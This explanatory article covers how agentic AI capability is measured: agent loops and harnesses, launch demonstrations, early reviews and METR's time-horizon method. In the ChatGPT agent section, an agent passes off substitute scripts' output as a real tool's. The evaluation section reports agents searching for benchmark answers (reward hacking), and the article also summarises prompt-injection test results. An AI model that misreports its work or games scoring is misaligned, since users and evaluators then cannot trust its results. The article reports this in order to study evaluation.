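# Measuring how much agentic capability a new AI model gains by default

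## What does it mean for a model to be agentic by default?

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it cannot open a file, run a program or look anything up. An AI agent is a language model with tools that runs in a loop, in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are the best-known examples. Others browse the web, operate desktop software or handle customer requests. When developers release a new model, they usually show it carrying out long tasks as an agent and publish its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

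People call a model "agentic" when it does this kind of work well. It is agentic *by default* to the extent that a user gets that ability without writing special prompts or building custom software. The *default gain* of a new model is its score minus the old model's score, where each runs without special prompting and the tester states the conditions. Stating the conditions is important because a model never works as an agent on its own.

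### The agent loop

Anthropic's developer documentation page *How the agent loop works* describes one short job from start to finish. A user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is a code file. Before the loop begins, the software around the model sends it this request along with a system prompt (standing instructions that come before anything the user types), descriptions of the tools and any earlier conversation.

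1. The model outputs a request to run the tests. The software runs them and sends back the result: three failures.
2. The model outputs a request to read the code and the test file. The software returns the contents of both.
3. The model outputs an edit to the code and a request to run the tests again. The software makes the edit and runs the tests, and all three pass.
4. The model outputs a plain sentence reporting the fix, with no tool request in it. The loop ends.

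The model only produces text, some of it in a format that the software recognises as a request. The software carries out every action on the computer. GitHub, in the documentation for its command-line agent, calls the software's role "purely mechanical": it runs the tools, calls the model again, and lets the model determine when to stop.

This software is the *harness*, which many researchers call a scaffold, and it does a little more than mechanical work. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what OpenAI's harness puts in the prompt before the user's request: instructions written for that particular model, a list of tools, a note on which folders the model may write to and when it should ask permission, and the current working directory. After every tool call, the harness adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt again. Once the prompt passes a certain length,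 the harness replaces the history with a shorter version. If the model then ignores something the user said an hour ago, the shortening may be the cause.

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, therefore define an agent as a pair, model plus harness. The model supplies language understanding, reasoning, plans and proposed actions. The harness settles what the model sees, which actions it can take, what carries over from one step to the next, and how anyone catches an error. The same point holds for testing. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a test of "an agent" is a test of the harness and the model working together. (An *evaluation harness* is something else again: the software that hands out the test tasks and grades the results.)

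### A score and its conditions

Two other settings affect a run. *Reasoning effort* controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers or acts. Anthropic's kit for building agents offers five levels, from "low" to "max", and the lower ones use fewer tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A *token budget* caps how much text the model may process and produce over a whole run. Developers also cap the number of turns or the money spent, but Anthropic's kit sets neither cap by default. With a cap of two tool-using turns, the job above would have stopped just before the edit and counted as a failure, even with the same model, harness and prompt.

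A score on a given benchmark is therefore best written with its conditions attached:

**S(model, harness, prompt, effort, budget)**

The system prompt is strictly part of the harness, but it is listed separately because developers often change it alone, and small changes can matter. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a version of Claude Code, shipped on 16 April 2026, whose system prompt told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but on one test in a later, broader set, the score fell by 3% for two different models. Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days. S is also an average, because a model's output varies between runs and testers have to repeat each task to get a stable figure.

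A claim that omits any of the five terms is incomplete. "Model X scores 60%" could be true at high effort and false at low. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that a claim about a model's capabilities that omits how the testers ran it is a claim about a testing configuration. They audited academic papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. Among the papers on reasoning models, which can think at length before they answer, only 21.2% of the full texts and 2.2% of the abstracts reported whether reasoning was on or off, the most basic fact about effort. The audit did not cover developers' own launch material, but readers of that material face the same problem.

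### Two defaults and an elicited best

"Default" has two common meanings, and they fill in the terms of S differently.

The first is the *standard harness*, a simple harness that the tester uses unchanged for every model, with the same prompt, effort policy and budget. Only the first term of S varies. The result shows what happens when one model replaces another in the same setup.

The second is the *shipped settings*, meaning the harness, system prompt and options that a developer turns on in its own product. All of these can change along with the model. Anthropic began tuning Claude Code for Opus 4.7 a few weeks before the model's release, and Codex comes with separate instruction files for particular models. Customers can use the result to see what they will get when they open the product.

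A product's default settings can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February 2026 with effort set to high. On 4 March it lowered the default to medium because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. Users complained that the tool felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. In the meantime, Claude Code users could have switched back to high effort, and Anthropic put up notices to tell them so, but most stayed on medium. Fortune (2026) reported in April that people paying for the Pro versions of Cowork, another Anthropic product, or of the Claude desktop program could not change the default at all, so they could use only the capability the model had at that setting.

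The *elicited best* contrasts with both defaults. It is the best performance anyone has drawn out of the model through *elicitation*, which can involve prompting, better tools, extra computation or fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples). It is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, advises testers to aim for a score that reflects what someone could plausibly achieve by improving on the model, rather than the model exactly as it is. One reason is that a person who misuses a model may well fine-tune it or write better prompts first. The *elicitation gap* is the elicited best minus the default score. Because "default" is ambiguous, a report of the gap should also state the conditions under which it was measured.

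In a paper on large language model (LLM) agents, *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain why these numbers do not belong in one ranking. If two models score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark in a shared setup, the four-point gap is evidence of a difference between the models under that setup. If each model ran inside an agent that its own team had tuned, the gap is evidence of a difference between two complete systems, and the scores don't show how much of it is due to the model. The paper compares this to testing an engine on a bench and timing a lap in Formula 1. Both are valid measurements, but a fast lap does not prove that the engine is better, because lap time also depends on the driver, the tyres and the strategy.

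They ask evaluators to answer four questions before reporting a score:

- Is the thing under comparison a model inside a reference setup, or a complete agent?
- Which components did the tester hold fixed, which belong to the thing under comparison, and which did the tester vary on purpose?
- Does the result hold for one set of conditions, or is it a claim about robustness across several?
- Which other results come from compatible tests?

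The first two questions determine which parts of S belong to the competitor and which to the referee. The competitor is the model alone in a standard-harness score and the whole product in a shipped-settings score. Testing every model through a good commercial harness would better reflect the products people use, but Zhu and colleagues argue that such a harness is often built around one model, so a rival's score may measure how well it fits someone else's software. They concede that no reference harness is neutral either, which is why they want the test conditions reported with the claim.

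Which of two models scores higher can depend on what "default" means. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) compares three models under three harnesses on 100 programming tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. With the minimal harness, which had no retries and no checks on the model's work, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 55.0% of the tasks and the Chinese model GLM-5.1 solved 52.5%. With the fullest harness, which made the model check itself at every step, watched for repeated actions and could roll back to an earlier state, GLM-5.1 led by 65.5% to 63.5%. Each combination had only two runs, so a gap of 2.5 points is five attempts out of 200, and chance could easily have produced this particular reversal.

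The mechanism they propose is still plausible. A harness that forces a model to verify its work helps a model that is often confidently wrong more than a cautious one, so the same harness improvement can erase a small lead. Shipped settings can also change the order, since one company may tune its harness harder than another or choose a higher default effort level.

### Capability and propensity

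Scores also mix what a model can do, its *capability*, with what it tends to do, its *propensity*. Suppose the failing tests from earlier expect a login to expire after 30 minutes, but a comment in the code says 60. Two models could both be able to write either fix in seconds, but one stops to ask the user which figure is right, while the other follows the tests, edits the code and reports that it has finished.

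The harness treats a question to the user the same way as a final answer. The loop ends whenever the model outputs a message without a tool request, and, as Bolin notes of Codex, that message may be a question. On an automated benchmark nobody is there to answer, so the model that asks fails and the model that guesses passes. With a person at the keyboard, the model that asks may well be more useful, because the other may have built the wrong number into the product. The difference in score is real, but it reflects a difference in propensity. A tester can check whether the model that asked had the capability by answering its question and letting the run continue.

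Stopping when a task gets difficult would make an agent's run fail under some harnesses, but it can go with higher scores under a harness that prompts the agent to continue. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, changed a single instruction so that a Codex-based agent would stop and report when it ran into difficulty. A script then prompted it to continue, without human help. Mean scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player must discover, rose in all four configurations tested. The agent also used more computation, and Rodionov could not separate the effect of the extra computation from that of better use of what the agent already knew.

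A default score should reflect a model's propensities as well as its capabilities, because both affect what users get. If a model finishes a task only when it is told not to stop and ask, its default score is lower than its capability, and the difference is part of the elicitation gap.

### How post-training raises the default

Developers first train a model to predict text, using a very large dataset. *Post-training* is all the training after that, and it teaches the model to follow instructions and use tools. It is the main reason models can do more with a plain prompt than they used to.

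Guo and colleagues describe four overlapping phases of work on agents. At first, people worked on the prompt, for instance by asking the model to reason step by step or showing it worked examples. Then they built ways to fetch the right documents and memories, and after that harnesses that could check results and recover from errors. In the fourth phase, developers train models in interactive environments to plan, call tools, check intermediate results and recover from mistakes by themselves. This training moves ability from the prompt or harness into the model, so in the notation, S rises at the plainest settings without a better prompt. METR (2024) was already measuring how OpenAI's post-training affected performance on agent tasks when the models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

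How much users gain from a new model depends on the prompt they already use. Suppose an old model scores 40 with a plain prompt and 50 with an elaborate one that some users have refined over months. The new model scores 55 with the plain prompt and 57 with the elaborate one. The default gain is 15 points, but users who already had the elaborate prompt gain only 7. Both figures are correct, but a launch announcement that gave only the default gain would mislead these users, who are the most experienced customers.

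Harnesses may still matter as models improve. Guo and colleagues expect the division of labour between model and harness to shift, with the harness still providing access to the outside world, stored state and safety controls. Zhang and colleagues point out that harnesses have become more complex as models have improved; the makers of Claude Code redesigned its components rather than removing them. Rodionov found that an agent with procedures made for ARC-AGI-3 beat his general-purpose agent even on GPT-5.6-sol, the stronger of the two models he used. The procedures contained no extra facts about the games. Post-training improves a model's default performance, but better harnesses can at the same time raise the best performance that can be elicited from it, so the gap between the two may not close.

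## What does a launch demonstration show, and what does it leave out?

When a developer launches a model, many people see a demonstration before they see a score. It may be a video or livestream of an agent completing a long task, or the finished work itself. A demonstration shows that the agent completed the task at least once. It usually leaves out most of the other information viewers would need to judge what they would get by default: the success rate, the number of attempts, the prompt, the cost, how much people helped and why the developer picked the task.

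### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. It was a version of ChatGPT with its own virtual computer, a visual and a text-only web browser, a terminal for running code, and connections to apps such as Gmail. In the launch post, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), the company gave three examples of requests that users could now make:

- look at my calendar and brief me on upcoming client meetings, using recent news
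- plan and buy the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four
- analyse three competitors and make a slide deck

On the same day, OpenAI published the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety and capability tests. Its tests covered different questions from the ones these examples raise. In the breakfast example, the agent could buy the wrong product, a mistake OpenAI warns of in the system card. But the tests on this point measured whether the agent asked for permission, and a user can still approve the wrong groceries. The agent asked before every financial transaction in the test and before 91.0% of all the actions that required permission, a figure OpenAI considers an underestimate.

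The calendar briefing gives the agent access to private data while it reads web pages, and an attacker can hide instructions in a page to make the agent send that data elsewhere. OpenAI tested attacks of this kind in which the agent would have to fetch the data itself. In the visual browser, the model resisted 67% of them, compared with 75% for the o3 version of Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent. OpenAI ran this test without the product's other protections.

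The slide deck comes closest to having a success rate. Experts judged the agent's output to be at least as good as that of skilled humans in roughly half the cases on OpenAI's internal benchmark of professional work, which included tasks such as a competitive analysis of urgent-care providers. OpenAI warned that the slide feature was in beta and that its output could look rudimentary.

Outside testers saw more of how the agent behaved on long tasks. Seven experts in biology and biosecurity rated it about as good as a specialist at answering questions but weaker at tasks that required it to act, where it gave incomplete responses and had technical glitches. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, asked the agent to use a protein design tool, which the agent could not install. It wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's, so someone who saw only the finished work could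 have thought the agent had succeeded. During another SecureBio test, the product seemed to change. The agent stopped running long chains of searches and code and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, and its scores fell below o3's.

OpenAI now heads the launch post with the notice "This launch post is outdated" and points readers to newer products.

### What one success proves

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 30% of the time, and its developer films five attempts. All five fail with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the developer has an 83% chance of getting at least one success to publish. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time would almost certainly produce one too. The better agent is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely to yield a successful video, so a viewer learns very little from the video about which of the two agents it shows.

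A success is better evidence if the developer commits in advance to publishing whatever happens. An agent with success rate *p* succeeds *n* times in *n* independent tries with probability *pⁿ*. At 95% confidence, *n* straight successes exclude the rates that would make this probability smaller than 5%:

**p < 0.05^(1/n)**

At 95% confidence, one success in a single unselected try rules out only success rates below 5%. Twenty successes in twenty tries rule out rates below 86%. If the published success is the best of five tries, it rules out only rates below about 1%, because an agent that succeeds once in a hundred tries has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in five.

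The same arithmetic applies to small tests in formal reports. According to the system card, ChatGPT agent passed 8 out of 8 manual tests of whether it would share sensitive data by mistake. Passing all eight rules out pass rates below 69%, so even if the eight tasks were a fair sample, the agent could still fail three times in ten. In a simulated attack on an online retailer's network, the agent failed all 30 tries without hints, which rules out success rates above about 10% in that setup. OpenAI adds that better prompting or a different harness might improve the agent's performance.

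The developer also chooses the task, and that choice can matter more than the number of takes. OpenAI's 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives results for SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. The older model GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If its chance of success had been 55.9% on every task, four attempts would have solved 96% of them. Its failures must therefore have fallen largely on the same tasks, with nearly a third unsolved after four attempts and others solved reliably. A developer who films a task the model solves reliably can truthfully say it took only one take, but the viewer learns nothing about the other tasks.

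Picking the best take also requires knowing which take worked. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, ChatGPT agent scored 41.6% in one attempt. When OpenAI ran up to eight attempts and kept the one with the highest self-reported confidence, the score rose only to 44.4%. The launch post also defines a measure called oracle@64, which uses the true grades to pick the best of 64 runs on each task. A developer choosing a take for a video can select this way, but a user who doesn't already know the answer can't.

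Editing can also mislead viewers. In December 2023 Google released a video in which its Gemini model seemed to respond to speech and live video, but Google had used still frames and typed prompts, as BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* explains. A Google vice president told Fortune (2023) that the prompts and responses were real and that the company had shortened parts for brevity. OpenAI was more open about its GPT-6 Astra clips, calling them "edited excerpts" in a footnote and explaining that the times shown are those of the actual runs. In March 2024 the startup Cognition announced that its coding agent Devin had "completed real jobs on Upwork", a freelancing site, according to a launch statement quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Is the “AI developer” a threat to jobs*. The software developer Carl Brown went through Cognition's video and objected that Devin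 had not completed the advertised task and had generated errors in its own code. Devin failed most of its assigned tasks in a later test, covered in TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks*.

### Three large projects from 2026

Some of the most ambitious demonstrations of 2026 were finished works whose makers published the code and described their methods. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) describes a web browser built by agents at Cursor, a coding tool company. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes a project at Anthropic to write a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Anthropic also published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

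| | Web browser | C compiler | Fermat's Last Theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Hundreds, for close to a week | 16, for two weeks | Dozens, for 11 days |
| Model | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Internal model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Cost | No separate figure; trillions of tokens across Cursor's experiments | Just under $20,000; 140 million output tokens | About 6 billion output tokens |
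| Human direction | None during the run, by Cursor's account | Specification, tests and roles for the agents | One-line goal and occasional priorities |
| Custom software | System of planners, workers and judges | Restart loop, task locks, tests | Prove2Me platform and a multi-agent harness |
| Result | Over 1 million lines; runs, with visible errors | 100,000 lines; compiles Linux | 13 million lines; a complete proof |

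Carlini's harness was simple. Claude Code eventually stops and waits for the user, so he put it in a loop that started a new session whenever one ended. The agents chose their own next tasks and claimed them by writing text files. Most of his effort went into the tests. When the agents began to compile Linux, for instance, they all hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini wrote a test that compiled most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and the remaining files with Claude's compiler, so that each agent could find a different bug.

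He also acknowledges the compiler's limitations. It relies on GCC for one step of starting Linux on x86 machines. Its own assembler and linker, which handle the last stages of compilation, were still buggy, so he used GCC's for the demo video. The programs it produces are less efficient than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler project LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

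Carlini had given earlier models the same project. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a compiler that passed large test suites, but that compiler could not compile any large real project, while the one Opus 4.6 produced could. This comparison is better evidence of progress than a single success. But Carlini does not report the harness or budget for the earlier attempts, so some of the improvement may have come from better tests or more computation.

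The proof's success depended on the harness. In Anthropic's first attempts, the agents soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after the team switched to Prove2Me, a harness that members of Columbia University's DAPLab helped to build. DAPLab (2026) describes Prove2Me's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. Agents used the tree to decide what to prove next, and they could search plain-language descriptions of the statements to find results to reuse.

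People contributed little during the run. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that they wrote no mathematics, and no Lean beyond the goal. A typical instruction was that one topic "sounds high priority". However, the agents had a published human proof to follow, and they adapted 106 files from earlier projects. CodingFleet lists Claude Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens. At that price the run's output would cost about $300,000, though the run used an internal model that customers could not buy.

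Cursor also tried designs that failed. At first, all its agents had equal status and claimed tasks through a shared file. Twenty agents did about as much work as two or three and avoided the difficult parts. Cursor then divided the roles. Planners created tasks, workers completed them, and a judge decided after each cycle whether to continue. Lin concludes that the harness and the models matter, "but the prompts matter more."

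At first, an outside developer writing as embedding-shapes (2026) could not find any version of the browser's code that compiled cleanly. A few days later, after Cursor had added build instructions, Willison (2026) got a working browser window, as he reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a post named after Lin's. The pages were legible and mostly correct, with some obvious errors, such as a huge plus icon near Google's search button. According to *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026), Cursor's chief executive had claimed only that the browser "kind of works".

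### How much of this was default?

In all three projects, the models wrote the code or proofs themselves and often decided what to work on next. But the projects needed custom software to keep the work going for days and to stop the agents from interfering with one another. A customer who typed "build a web browser" into an ordinary coding agent that January would probably have got part of a browser before the agent stopped to ask a question or report its progress.

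A second browser project suggests that Cursor's elaborate harness did work that an engineer would otherwise have done. In response to the hype around Cursor's browser, embedding-shapes built one with a single Codex agent in three days and 20,000 lines of code. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, found that it displayed his site well, apart from a missing image. He had expected a basic browser to need a sophisticated multi-agent harness and millions of lines of code. This browser needed neither, but a talented engineer steered the agent throughout, whereas Cursor's agents ran without anyone steering them.

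Custom software can also become part of the default quickly. The month after the browser, Cursor offered customers a version of the harness it had developed for that experiment (*Expanding our long-running agents research preview*). Prove2Me is open to anyone. Anthropic's researchers tried it with three personal Claude subscriptions, and in three days the agents produced a computer-checked proof of Vinogradov's theorem, which is about writing odd numbers as sums of three primes. A demonstration that depends on special software may therefore overstate what customers get at launch but still be a good guide to what they will get a few months later.

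### Reviews by early testers

Developers often give a few outsiders access before launch. Their reviews fall between a demonstration and a test, because the reviewer chooses the tasks, usually works in the shipped product and can describe what went wrong. Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, tried Claude Fable 5 before its release in June 2026. He asked it in Claude Code for a map of how far a traveller could get from various cities in a given time, using one casual paragraph with no technical instructions. The agent worked for hours, started other agents to research travel times and collected details of more than 2,200 flights. Mollick noticed that the times for remote places such as Greenland were only estimates, and told it to find real ones.

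Mollick had tried this task on many earlier models, and none had been even halfway useful. This comparison comes close to measuring the default gain because it uses the same task, a plain prompt and a shipped product, but it covers only one task, which he chose himself. His most ambitious project was software for calibrating human and AI judgements of research data, and the agent worked on it for nine and a half hours. He found and corrected some errors, but he spent only an hour with the results and expected that bugs remained. A reviewer's verdict on work this long depends on how much of it they have checked.

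Some reviewers count how many times they help the model, which launch videos almost never report. In CACM's *Claude 4's Agency in Practice*, the engineering manager Jenil Shah describes asking three Claude models in 2025 to build a plugin that sends tasks from a to-do app to an AI service. Opus 4 had it working after two follow-up prompts, while the older Sonnet 3.7 had no fully working plugin after more than ten interactions. Each model had only one try, though, so the difference could be due to chance. If both models succeeded half the time, the newer one would succeed and the older one fail in a quarter of such comparisons.

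Reviewers are also in a hurry, and they choose what to publish. Willison (2026), in *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5*, had used the model for about five and a half hours when he wrote that the challenge was finding tasks it couldn't do. Every's *Vibe Check*, also from release day, features projects its reviewers built with a single prompt. Such reviews are good evidence that the model needs little prompting to produce something impressive, but much weaker evidence of how often it fails.

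### The case for demonstrations

Benchmarks cover only what someone has already thought to test, and models already score near the maximum on many of them. OpenAI's launch scores for GPT-6 Astra include 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacking software, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, so a better model could hardly improve on either. Some tasks are also far too large to use as benchmarks, such as a proof with 29,500 intermediate theorems, which testers could not repeat twenty times with every new model. Bill Chen, who evaluates models at OpenAI, told Goldman that Cursor's browser was exciting because it was a real, practical example of what a model could do rather than an academic benchmark result.

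One success can also refute a claim that models cannot do something. In January 2026 Willison predicted that by 2029 someone would have built a full web browser mostly with AI. Days later, after trying Cursor's browser, he wrote that he might have been off by three years. Carlini chooses tasks that models can only just manage because he wants to help people prepare for what later models will do reliably. Such evidence is much stronger when the code is public than when there is only a video, since outsiders can run the code and find its faults.

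The missing success rate matters more when a failure has worse consequences. Lean rejects incorrect proofs, so the agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem could fail as often as their budget allowed without making the final result less certain. An attacker can often try again too, and OpenAI's hacking tests measure whether the agent succeeds within 12 attempts. But someone who asks an agent to buy breakfast for four wants the right ingredients on the first try, and a video of one success is poor evidence that the agent will get them.

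## How does a systematic evaluation measure an agent's capability?

A systematic evaluation measures an agent's success rate, which a demonstration leaves out. The tester chooses the tasks before seeing any results, runs the agent on each one several times, and counts both successes and failures. METR's time-horizon evaluation converts those counts into one figure per model, the length of task at which METR predicts the agent will succeed 50% of the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the task.

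David Rein of METR, who worked on the method, explains the reason for it in the podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (Filan, 2026). The tasks in an ordinary benchmark tend to be about equally hard, so models fail nearly all of them at first and pass nearly all a few years later. Testers then need a new benchmark, whose scores aren't comparable with the old one's. Measuring tasks by how long they take humans puts very easy and very hard tasks on one scale, so testers can compare models released years apart.

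### Timing people

METR begins by paying people to do the tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. Rein's examples give an idea of the range:

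- A few seconds: pick the file most likely to contain a password from a short list of names.
- A few minutes: write a script of 20 or 30 lines to process a small table of data.
- About eight hours: repair a neural network after someone has scrambled its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its inputs.

The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If three people take one hour, one hour and eight hours, the geometric mean is two hours (the cube root of 1 × 1 × 8), while the ordinary average is three hours and twenty minutes. METR prefers the geometric mean because one very slow person affects it less.

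This calculation ignores the people who failed. If one expert finishes in two hours and another gives up after six, two hours is probably too low an estimate of how long the task takes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

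The estimated growth rate of horizons is much more robust, changing by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. METR uses the same human times for every model, so an error in them mostly shifts all the horizons together. A comparison between an old and a new model is therefore more trustworthy than either horizon on its own. The growth rate could still be wrong if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

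The time a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty. Filan points out that multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation may each take a couple of minutes for people who know how, though far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein answers that METR wants to leave expertise out of the measure. Models could already solve olympiad mathematics that very few people can do, yet they often failed at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. He thinks task length may come closer to measuring agency, since longer tasks tend to require more actions, but he calls this speculative.

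### Choosing a harness

METR next tries the new model on a small *development set* of tasks. It uses these tasks to choose a harness, which may be a research harness such as ReAct or a product such as Claude Code or Codex, and to fix failures caused by the setup.

Such failures are common. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes several from a large test of agents. OpenAI removed one option from its API for o3 and o4-mini, which broke several harnesses. A software library that connects harnesses to models did not at first support reasoning for GPT-5. Testers who miss such a fault will publish a score that is too low and attribute it to the model.

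The reported scores come from a separate, larger *test set*. Suppose a tester has ten equally good harnesses, and the model would solve 50% of tasks with any of them in the long run. If the tester tries each harness on 100 test tasks, each score will typically be off by about five points through chance alone, and the best of the ten will on average be nearly 58%. Publishing that score would overstate the model's success rate by almost eight points on average. Choosing the harness on one set of tasks and scoring it on another avoids this.

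METR can choose a different harness for each model, so its horizons don't come from a standard harness in the strict sense. They also include a little elicitation that an ordinary user might not do, although METR's estimates moved only slightly when it changed its evaluation software in January 2026.

### Six runs per task

METR then runs the agent on every test task six times, up to a limit on tokens and time. The repeats show how failures are spread across tasks. GPT-5, for instance, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. The chance that it completes a given two-hour task therefore depends on the task, and is often far from 50%.

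This pattern also limits how much repeated runs can improve precision. Suppose a tester draws 30 tasks at random from a large pool in which the agent always solves a third, never solves a third and solves the remaining third half the time. With one run per task, the standard error of its success rate (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 9 points. Six runs per task reduce it to just under 8. More runs could not bring it below about 7.5, because the remaining error comes from which 30 tasks the tester drew. Using 60 tasks with one run each would reduce it to about 6.5 points. When comparing two models, testing both on the same tasks also helps, because neither gets an easier set by chance.

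After the runs, METR checks that the token budget was large enough and looks for *reward hacking*, in which an agent satisfies the scoring rule without doing the task. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before METR sets the final scores. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that searched the website Hugging Face for the benchmark and its answers instead of solving the problem. A tester who looked only at final answers would have counted these runs as successes.

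### Fitting the curve

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, which predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. If *t* is the human time in minutes, the predicted chance is

**p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b log₂ t)))**

The fit finds the values of *a* and *b* that best match the runs. A higher *a* raises the chance of success at every length, and a higher *b* makes it fall faster each time the task doubles in length. For an invented agent with *a* = 4 and *b* = 0.5, the predictions are:

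| Time a skilled person needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 88% |
| 37 minutes | 80% |
| 64 minutes | 73% |
| 256 minutes (about 4 hours) | 50% |
| 1,024 minutes (about 17 hours) | 27% |

Solving the equation for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *q*:

**log₂ t = (a − ln(q / (1 − q))) / b**

At a 50% success rate, the logarithm on the right is zero, so log₂ *t* is 4 / 0.5 = 8 and the horizon is 2⁸ = 256 minutes. At 80%, the logarithm is about 1.39 and the horizon drops to about 37 minutes. An agent with a "four-hour horizon" can therefore still fail one in five tasks that take a person about 37 minutes.

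Two agents with the same 50% horizon can also differ in reliability. With *a* = 8 and *b* = 1, the 50% horizon is again 256 minutes, but the 80% horizon is 98 minutes. METR publishes both figures but not a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, all of them very short. The 99% horizon for the agent in the table would be about 26 seconds.

The curve also helps interpret a gain. If a newer model has *a* = 4.5 and the same *b*, its horizon doubles to 512 minutes, but its chance of success on a 256-minute task rises only from 50% to 62%. A customer who gives the agent tasks of that length would notice an improvement, but it probably would not feel like a doubling.

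Equal multiples of a time horizon may not represent equal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

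### A horizon is not a running time

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, though people often mistake it for how long an agent can work unattended. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might take an hour or less to finish a task that takes a person four hours.

An agent can run for a long time without having a long time horizon. The agents that built Cursor's web browser ran for close to a week, but an agent can also run for a week because it is stuck or has a thousand small jobs to do. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people could work on them in parallel. Its typical long task is closer to debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier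 attempts can understand.

### The November 2026 update

By early 2026 METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models precisely. If an agent solves almost every task, there are too few failures to fit the curve well, and many different curves match its results about equally well. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 version of the evaluation, gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6, which came out soon afterwards, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and the new estimate made her think this was much too low. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

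On 20 November METR published new measurements of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The update adds much longer tasks than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

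Horizons on METR's largely software tasks are now doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. In March 2025, METR first estimated that they had doubled every seven months since 2019, a little more than threefold growth a year. At the current rate, a frontier model released three or four months after the previous one should have about twice the previous model's horizon.

The results were weaker on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving, however. On evaluation design, METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline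 above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

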